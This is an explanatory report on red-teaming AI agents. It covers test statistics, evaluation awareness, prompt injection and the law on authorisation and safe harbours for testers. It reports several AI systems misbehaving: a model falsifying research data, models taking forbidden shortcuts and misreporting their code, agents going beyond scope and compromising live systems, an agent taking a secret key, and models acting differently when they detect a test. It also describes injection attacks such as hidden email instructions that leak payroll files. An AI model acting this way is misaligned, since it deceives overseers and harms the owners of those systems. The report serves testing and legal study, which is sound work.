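Suppose the invoice agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* clean runs. The team still can't rule out a rate of 1% or lower. At 1%, an agent that handles 10,000 invoices a day would make 100 mistakes a day.

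The true rate may be much lower, or zero. The team would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000. Running more tests matters because some serious failures are rare. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, according to OpenAI's system card. A team that stopped at 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. The rule also applies only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating a test 300 times with the same invoice gives little evidence of how the agent will handle a different one.

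The second calculation gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once over repeated attempts. If an attack works 5% of the time, it fails 95% of the time, and the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The attacker therefore has a 64% chance of at least one success. Sending 20 emails takes almost no money or effort. If the company blocks the sender after three emails, the chance falls to 14% without any change to the model.

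Measured results don't follow the formula closely. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported a similar gap in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a graphical environment without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200, where the formula again predicts almost 100%.

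Estimating an attacker's success over many attempts from an average success rate can mislead, because the average mixes easy and hard targets. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others. The average is 5%, and the standard formula for independent attempts would predict success on about 64% of the tasks after 20 attempts each. The attacker would actually succeed on about 44%, because half of the tasks can't be broken. The formula can also underestimate the risk. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its attack after each response did better than one that made the same number of separate attempts. Testers should therefore measure success at the number of attempts a real attacker could make, and use the formula only when they have nothing better.

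### Fixing the failure and testing again

The right repair depends on the kind of fault. ZwillGen distinguishes ordinary security flaws, unsafe model behaviour, faults in the software that coordinates the agent, and product designs that weaken security. An engineer can close an exposed connection, but a model that never stops trying may need more training, and an approval screen that hides what the user is approving needs a redesign. For the invoice agent, the cheapest repair may be to have a person phone the supplier whenever bank details change, which works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

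Majumdar and colleagues want teams to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and then check that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. They accept that an organisation needn't fix everything, but they regard the exercise as done for show if nobody acts on the results.

Retesting with the same attacks is necessary but not enough. OpenAI trained its GPT-Red attacker by having it attack other models while those models learned to resist, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. When OpenAI reran the human-written attacks from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. GPT-Red then wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, and just under 4% of its attempts worked. Rerunning the old attacks checked whether earlier repairs still held, but finding the remaining weaknesses required new attacks.

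Automated attackers make it easy to keep producing new attacks, and GPT-Red succeeded in more of the competition's scenarios than the human competitors had. Wallace and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-Red can replace people, who may think of situations or kinds of attack that it would never produce.

### How a result can mislead

#### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could take a forbidden shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark (a standard test), the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The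 experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative, but the difference between the two versions is large.

Developers now look for this awareness, but it is easier to measure than its effect on behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that its judges linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this figure doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days.

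OpenAI has some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement. When it excluded cases where either model had mentioned being tested from the replay of employees' coding tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they aren't real, the 60 attacks in 499 runs overstate the danger. But the institute says that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated and then gone beyond their scope. A team therefore can't dismiss an attack in a sandbox just because the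 agent seemed to know it was in one.

#### Models that cheat

A model cheats on a test when it gets the score without doing the task. This makes the model look more skilled than it is in a capability test, and can hide the behaviour the testers are looking for in a safety test. On first reading Fable 5.2's transcripts, peralice suspected that the graders had wrongly accused the model of cheating, because its account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had described. Graders should therefore check the work itself and verify the agent's report against it.

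Automated attackers can also break a test's rules. GPT-Red could have won easily by editing parts of the environment that no real outsider controls, so Wallace and colleagues checked each attack and gave no reward for invalid ones.

#### Environments unlike the real one

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would have to discover or guess much of this, so the researchers treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks within a single turn. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning for most of the models. Many developers test agents without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the company did this in its own agent tests. Such results probably also overstate the risk of the finished product.

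Other simplifications make an agent look safer than it is. A short test can't reveal a failure that takes a week to develop, and a simulated mailbox may lack the one badly configured account that an attacker could exploit. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that the same kind of attack often succeeded in a graphical one. A customer who read only the coding result would have been badly misled about the safety of an agent that uses a graphical interface.

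To measure how realistic its replayed coding tasks were, OpenAI showed a model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. For Astra's work, the model wrongly picked the simulated transcript 42.6% of the time. Perfect simulations would be picked 50% of the time, so these were good but still detectable.

The most realistic test environment is the live system. OpenAI tested one in its office, a vending machine run by an AI agent that takes customers' requests over Slack, sets prices and orders stock. The attacker, GPT-Red, practised on a simulation first. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The amounts were trivial, but the cancellation affected someone else's purchase, so even a test in the company's own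 office may need more than one person's permission.

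## Whose permission a test needs

OpenAI owned the vending machine, but that did not give it the consent of the customer who lost an order. This problem often arises in tests of agents, because agents use websites, mailboxes and software that belong to other people. One test may therefore need authorisation from several owners.

### Authorisation in American law

Section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and obtains information. It covers almost every computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and a victim can sue if the violation caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

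For years, courts disagreed about whether people who had permission to use a computer exceeded their authorised access by breaking the rules for using it. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that merely testing an AI service in breach of its terms could count as exceeding authorised access, depending on the court.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, used his valid login to search a police database in exchange for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. The Court held that, despite his corrupt purpose, he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to see the records. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A person exceeds authorised access by taking information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular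 files, folders or databases.

A finance clerk who is allowed to open supplier invoices and uses them to help a friend win a contract has not broken section 1030(a)(2), because he was authorized to open them, though his employer can dismiss him. If he guesses a password and opens the payroll folder, he has accessed files he was not authorized to open, which the section prohibits.

In a footnote in *Van Buren*, the Court left open whether a gate must be technical, like a password, or can also be a rule in a contract or policy. This matters to testers because many limits on AI services exist only in the terms of use. After *Van Buren*, breaking those terms probably does not by itself violate the CFAA, but a lawyer could still argue that a clear written rule closing off part of a system is a gate.

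Another part of the CFAA covers damage, which permission to enter a computer does not by itself authorize. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that the law defines damage broadly, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. A tester who has permission to read a supplier database may therefore break the law by deliberately corrupting it.

### Authorisation in British law

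A person commits an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 if they make a computer perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access "of the kind in question" and no consent to it from anybody who has that right.

The House of Lords considered those words in 1999, in a case about an American Express employee. Her login could open any customer's account, but her employer had authorised her to open only those assigned to her. She opened others and passed on details that were then used for fraud. The Lords held that permission to see some accounts was not permission to see others of the same type. A workplace rule was enough to make the access unauthorised, even with no technical barrier. An American court could reach the same result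 only if it counted such a rule as a gate.

In Britain, the exact wording of a tester's permission matters a great deal. If a scope document covers ten invented suppliers and a tester knowingly has the agent open a real supplier's file, it is no defence that the agent's account could also open that file.

### Prompt injection through an agent that has permission

Suppose a tester emails the invoice agent some hidden text, and the agent opens the payroll folder and sends back a list of salaries. The agent's account has permission to open the folder. The tester has no such permission, but never logged in or opened the folder directly. It is not obvious that anyone accessed a computer without authorisation.

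In 2024, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar argued in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that there is a reasonable case for liability, even when a security tester attacks a model in good faith. Their argument covers both attacks typed directly to the model and attacks hidden in material it reads. It depends on showing that the attacker entered a closed part of the system. Developers typically put a safety filter in front of the model and add hidden instructions, the system prompt, to whatever the user types, and a prosecutor could describe getting past these as such an entry. But *Van Buren* was about files, folders and databases, and a language model has no such obvious compartments. Albert and colleagues therefore consider the courts' definition of the "areas" inside an AI system crucial, and they accept that courts could read the law more narrowly.

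An article on Lawfare also argues that manipulating an AI system can be a cybercrime, but accepts that some manipulation may be protected speech or acceptable security research. By contrast, *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes a gap that a strict reading of *Van Buren* would leave in the law. A hidden instruction could succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access, because the attacker gets past no access barrier and the agent stays within its permissions.

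The same article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary text box on a website. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection illegal because it defeats the intended function of the software and breaks accepted norms for getting information from a server. The comparison helps prosecutors, since in both attacks the attacker uses a channel open to strangers and the victim's own software fetches the data. But an agent, unlike a search box, is meant to act on instructions in ordinary language, so it is harder to say where legitimate input ends.

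The case for liability looks stronger when an attacker obtains the contents of the payroll folder, which the company had closed to outsiders, than when someone gets a chatbot to write forbidden text. In the chatbot case, the attacker may have overcome only the model's training to refuse, which is hard to call a gate.

The British Act fits the payroll example more easily, because it covers making a computer perform a function in order to secure access. The email makes the agent's computer open the folder, and the agent's permission to open it is not consent to the sender's access. The company's acceptance of email from strangers would not help the sender much. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that people who run a mail system normally consent to receiving email, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system.

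For an invited tester, the owner's consent removes most of this uncertainty if it covers the payroll folder as well as the mailbox. The greater danger is an injection that reaches the wrong agent. If testers plant hidden instructions on a public web page, strangers' agents may read and follow them, so testers should use a page that only the target can open.

### When the user agrees and the website's owner objects

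The main American case on this question is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. It concerns Comet, a browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. According to the decision, Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

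Amazon told Perplexity before the launch, and again afterwards, that its AI products could not enter the store. It wanted Comet to identify itself in its user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. This would have let Amazon block the assistant, and Perplexity declined. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) accused it of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. Amazon alleges in its complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier within 24 hours. The parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

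#### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reported that Perplexity would have to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon".

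Her distinction follows *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had shown users their contacts from several social networks in one place and sent messages through Facebook. According to Mondaq's summary of the decision, a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords, and a third party that continues after a cease-and-desist letter does so without authorisation. No court had applied this rule to AI agents before the Perplexity case. Under the rule, a shopper's consent would not be enough once Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out.

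The injunction never took full effect. The judge gave Perplexity a week to seek a pause, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17 that the appeals court had put the order on hold during the appeal. On August 4, three judges set the injunction aside.

The Ninth Circuit left the rule on revoked permission in place. It held that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and the judges regarded Perplexity's assistant as a tool the user used to access Amazon. They added that courts should resolve genuine ambiguity in criminal laws in favour of the accused, and worried that Amazon's interpretation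 could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion legally and technically right. A software trade association disagreed, complaining that the judges ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant and left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The objection has some force because, although the user chose what to buy, Perplexity's servers determined how to navigate the site. The judges left open whether, on different facts, a company could control an assistant closely enough to count as entering the website.

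#### Where the case stands

On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the legal writer Yona. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, and the August ruling stands. That ruling settles only the preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit continues in the lower court.

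Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This allegation could matter because the August ruling depended on the evidence then before the judges. Amazon had also just begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching the Conditions of Use they had accepted as Amazon customers. The appeals court had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with users.

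#### What the ruling means for testers

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The ruling offers red teams only limited reassurance because it helped Perplexity, a company whose customers were using its tool. In a test, the tester is usually the user, so by the same reasoning the tester is the one who accesses the website. Many agents also run on their developer's servers and contact websites directly from there, which Perplexity's servers did not do on the evidence before the court.

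In a comment on McCarthy's (2026) blog post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves users, since website owners might now bring claims against them instead. He worries that people could face legal trouble for failing to check the terms of every site they visit, but he also sees the case for enforcing an owner's clear refusal. A tester has less excuse than a shopper for not checking a site's terms, because planning the test includes finding out which sites the agent will visit.

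Both sides of the prompt injection debate could also use the ruling. A defendant could point out that Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the assistant, and that the judges did not think this amounted to access. A prosecutor could answer that Comet's users wanted those instructions, whereas the victim of an injection does not know about the attacker's. The prosecutor could add that if an agent is only a tool, the attacker has used somebody else's tool to get into the payroll folder.

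### A travel-booking agent

A hypothetical travel firm wants to red-team an agent before launch. The agent runs on the firm's own server, stores files with a cloud host and uses a language model from an outside provider. It searches for and books flights on an airline's website, and reads a volunteer customer's mailbox to find out when she is travelling.

| Computer | Who controls it | Consent the firm has | What is missing |
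|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's server | The firm | Its own, from a manager with authority to give it | Permission for any systems it shares with partners |
| Cloud host | The hosting company | The hosting contract and any testing policy | Permission to attack shared infrastructure |
| Model provider | The provider | Terms for ordinary use | Permission to try to defeat safeguards |
| Airline website | The airline | At most, terms for ordinary visitors | Permission for the agent, for fake bookings and for attacks |
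| Customer's mailbox | The customer and her email company | The customer's, if she understands the test | The email company's permission for attacks, and a legal basis for using other people's data |

The large cloud hosts generally let customers test the resources they rent without asking first, but prohibit denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, and attacks on other customers. A human tester can follow those rules fairly easily. But an agent that starts in a firm's rented space and is told to find a missing file might discover a flaw in the host's shared software and use it to search another customer's storage. The firm's permission would not cover that search.

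#### The model provider's terms

When the firm tests its own agent for prompt injection, every hostile message also passes through the provider's model. Providers' terms commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, and automated monitoring may flag the test as misuse. The provider could then suspend the account, which would stop the test and possibly the firm's other products.

A provider may also call the conduct something worse than a breach of contract. Albert and colleagues recall that OpenAI, defending a copyright lawsuit, told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. This was OpenAI's argument, not a court finding. A firm can avoid such a dispute by asking the provider for written permission that specifies the account, the dates and the kinds of attack.

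#### The airline

The airline is the hardest owner to deal with, because it has no part in the project. Searching public fares carries the least risk under the CFAA, because the same appeals court held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting data from public pages probably was not access without authorisation. That argument is much weaker once the agent logs in or makes a booking. The firm's server connects to the airline directly, so the firm cannot use Perplexity's main defence. If the airline has already told the firm to keep its agents away, *Power Ventures* applies almost fully.

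Airlines are evidently following the issue, since their American trade body, Airlines for America, filed a brief in the Perplexity case. A test can also harm them without breaking into any system, because an agent that makes 300 fake reservations may hold seats that real passengers want. The firm can avoid most of these problems by building an imitation of the booking site and using the real one only for a few agreed checks.

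#### The mailbox and the people in it

The customer can give the agent access to her mailbox, but the firm should tell her that it will attack the agent there. Agreeing to let an agent look for flight times does not mean she has agreed to receive emails designed to make it leak her messages. If she volunteers a work account, her employer may have to agree too.

Her consent does not cover other people's information in her inbox, which may include a friend's passport number, a colleague's itinerary or a relative's request for a wheelchair. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, the firm needs a legal basis for using information about identifiable people, and she cannot consent on behalf of other adults. The firm might rely on its legitimate interest in making the agent safe, but it would have to show that the test needs their data and that their interests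 don't outweigh its own. It would struggle to show this need if an invented mailbox would work just as well. Health information, such as the wheelchair request, also has extra protection.

Once the agent reads an email, the text may also go to the model provider and into the test logs, and deleting the original message does not remove those copies. A firm that needs a real mailbox should limit the agent to a folder of travel confirmations and agree in advance how long it will keep the transcripts.

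### Material that consent cannot make lawful

Some material, most clearly sexual images of children, is illegal to produce even if every computer's owner agrees to the test. A developer has good reason to check whether its model can generate such images, but American federal law has no general exception for red-teaming. In November 2025, the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to carry out these tests. A contractor relying on that permission would need to confirm that the rules are in force and that the authorisation covers its own work. Unlike a text-only model, an agent with a browser could also download illegal images that nobody asked it to find.

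### What a scope document can settle

The people who sign a scope document can agree on which accounts and folders testers may open, and whether testers may use a password or key that the agent finds. Without a rule on found passwords and keys, the two sides could later disagree, as they might have over the OpenAI agent that took a secret key to read Slack messages while debugging. The document should also set out how an owner can withdraw consent, and it should require testers to stop when someone does.

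An organisation cannot give permission that belongs to someone else. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test courthouses, including by breaking in at night. The local sheriff arrested two testers inside the Dallas County courthouse. They had a letter from the state, but the sheriff argued that the state could not authorise a break-in at a county-owned building. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. Before an agent test begins, someone should check that each person who signs has the power to grant the access.

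A scope document also doesn't keep an agent inside its limits. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that several of its models had compromised three companies' live systems. Ballard Spahr (2026) says a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet during testing. A scope document could have put those companies off limits, but it would not have cut the connection. Testers need to block every address the scope document doesn't permit, and check that the block works before they start the agent.

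## Independent testers and safe harbours

An independent tester often has nobody to sign a scope document. Suppose the invoice agent is a commercial product, and a university researcher with no ties to its developer buys an ordinary subscription. She sends hidden instructions to a mailbox she has set up, finds that the agent forwards private files to strangers, and wants to publish. Her finding could help every customer, but she has probably broken the subscription terms.

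### What an uninvited tester risks

A developer's easiest response to an independent tester is to close the tester's account, which it can do without going to court. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. People can study a search engine without logging in, but the leading AI models generally require an account, so a ban can end a tester's project.

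The developer could also sue her for breach of contract. It might struggle to show that one test cost it much money, but defending even a weak claim is expensive. If she broke the encryption on the agent's software to read its hidden instructions, the developer might add a claim under section 1201, the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks. A computer misuse claim would depend on whether she was authorised to access each part of the system she reached.

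A tester who publishes a finding may be sued for defamation if the developer says that the finding is false and has damaged its reputation. In England, she would have to prove that what she wrote was substantially true. Her records should include failed runs, because an attack on an agent may fail when an expert repeats it for the court.

### How the risks affect research

In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) study how legal risks affect people's work. They interviewed dozens of computer science researchers in the United States and Britain, as well as lawyers and other professionals who had together helped thousands more. They kept participants anonymous and did not link one person's quotations, because some stories would have identified the teller.

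The participants named contract law far more often than any other risk, because essential research often involves breaking a product's terms of service. Next came the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (which contains section 1201), defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud, in that order. Fraud comes up when researchers use false details to open test accounts. The ranking reflects how often participants mentioned each risk, which may differ from how often anyone sues or prosecutes. The Computer Misuse Act, for instance, may still be a serious risk for researchers in Britain despite its low rank.

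Some participants had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research. Others had found security flaws and kept them secret for fear of legal consequences, which Pisaniello and colleagues call stockpiling. A stranger offered one researcher a large sum to hand over such a stockpile and stay silent. The researcher reported being tempted but refusing. Another participant had spent many months in prison.

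Some researchers carried on despite the risks, and lawyers said that companies often drop a legal threat once the researcher has a lawyer. But a university's lawyers work for the university, and participants' experiences with institutional lawyers were more often bad than good. People who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt safer in industry.

The study is good evidence that legal risk stops some useful research, but it can't show how much. Researchers with a bad experience may have been more willing to talk, and the study covers computer science generally, with no separate results for people who test agents. The evidence on AI is thinner, because it comes from informal discussions that Longpre et al. had among themselves and with colleagues. They reported that researchers might choose safer topics, such as a model's text, over riskier ones, such as its use of tools.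 If that is still true, independent testers may be avoiding tool use, the feature that makes agents dangerous.

### The protections since 2022

#### The Justice Department's charging policy

In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Under the definition that Longpre and colleagues quote, the researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety. The test of the invoice agent fits this definition well, since the researcher attacked her own mailbox and was looking for a leak.

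The Justice Department's policy restrains only federal prosecutors. States have their own computer crime laws, and the developer can still sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The department could also change the policy without asking Congress.

The policy also covers only security flaws. If the researcher tested whether the agent delays payments to suppliers with foreign names, she would be looking for discrimination, which may not count as a security flaw. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, praised the policy in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* but warned that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, but had not received that guidance when it launched its own framework in 2026.

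#### The 2024 proposal to developers

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people from legal action if they meet stated conditions. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked major AI developers for two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. A researcher would want both, because a developer that promised only not to sue could still end her study by closing her account.

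The proposal covers models already on the market and extends beyond security to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids people to provoke, so it would include the discrimination test. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* presents the same proposal, under which the protection would apply even when research exposed a company to criticism. In return, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid causing harm.

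Developers were free to ignore the proposal, and they did not adopt most of it. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

#### The Copyright Office's decision

Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 for work on the trustworthiness of AI. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of legal protection. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption on the Copyright Office's advice.

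The reason for the refusal was partly good news for testers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose Hacking Policy Council had asked for this clarification, the Office considered that section 1201 did not apply to three common techniques: using prompt injection or other hostile prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

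An exemption would have given researchers firmer protection than the Office's reading, which covers only those techniques and which a judge could disagree with. The reading is still useful to a researcher who receives a threatening letter. Breaking encryption for AI research other than security research probably remains unlawful. Security researchers have a temporary exemption, but some told Pisaniello and colleagues in interviews that it did not fully remove their worries.

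A technique can also be lawful under section 1201 but risky under another law. If the developer bans the invoice researcher and she opens a second account, she has probably broken her contract, even though she hasn't bypassed a copyright lock. Using a false name could also lead to an accusation of fraud. If the developer has also told her in writing to stay away, it could cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures* to argue that she no longer has authorisation under the CFAA.

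The Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027. It opened the last round in June 2023, about 16 months before deciding it. If it has kept to the same timetable, the next round is already under way. The temporary exemption for security research will also need renewing in that round.

#### HackerOne's 2026 framework

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and, according to CyberScoop, to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The promise covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or provoke unintended behaviour. Companies also state that they authorise the research, which could help a tester defend against a computer misuse claim as well as a contract claim.

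HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guide for companies and researchers, adds two principles that would help in a dispute. A company should not decide alone whether a test was in good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection afterwards because it dislikes the result. But adopting the safe harbour doesn't change which systems a company lets people test, so a company could adopt it and still exclude its AI agent from testing.

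It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour, since neither HackerOne's guide nor CyberScoop's report names one. The guide mentions General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence, but as examples of organisations that offer safe harbours for security research generally. HackerOne turns its older safe harbour on by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do display a badge on their HackerOne page, so a tester should look for it before starting.

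CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control over outside testing, and that neither company answered its questions. OpenAI chooses members of a red-teaming network and commissions work from them. Anthropic asks researchers, in its disclosure policy, to do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw exists and to coordinate with the company on when to publish. Someone testing an agent may struggle to keep to that minimum, because the agent chooses many of the steps.

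### Whether a safe harbour would protect attackers

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. The threat can work even if companies rarely carry it out. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers wait for someone else to try something first, then copy whatever went unpunished. They also criticise programmes in which a developer selects its own testers, because researchers who know someone at the company seem more likely to be chosen.

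Developers have a serious reason to want discretion over which accounts to suspend, because a researcher and a thief may send an agent exactly the same request to find a password and copy a customer's files. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to keep an account open, thieves would claim it too. Longpre and colleagues accept that the terms of service deter misuse, and propose two ways to tell researchers from bad actors. A trusted university or nonprofit could vouch for researchers before they start, or the developer could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

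Vouching would keep out most impostors, but it could exclude skilled testers who have no institution to vouch for them. Anyone can appeal a suspension, but only after it has interrupted their work. A developer could offer both, so that established researchers avoid interruptions and everyone else has some recourse.

The fear of misuse is a much better argument against the technical safe harbour than against the legal one. Closing an account may stop an attack in progress, and a developer shouldn't have to wait for proof of bad faith. But a promise not to sue honest researchers gives an attacker very little, because the attacker doesn't qualify for it and probably wasn't worried about a contract claim. One researcher similarly told Pisaniello and colleagues that terms of service don't stop real adversaries. Developers could therefore make the legal promise now and keep their power to suspend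 suspicious accounts.

### Outsiders with an invitation

Evaluators invited by the developer avoid most of these risks because the developer consents to the test. In exchange, they usually accept limits on what they can see and publish.

#### Anthropic's terms

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require it to remove certain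 sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

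METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, though they can't check METR's reasoning. The report didn't describe a red-teaming exercise, but if a red-team report were redacted in a similar way, customers could read that an agent is safe while seeing few of the results that support that conclusion.

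#### OpenAI's terms

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would work with it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks OpenAI may well have met a separate commitment under a White House accord.

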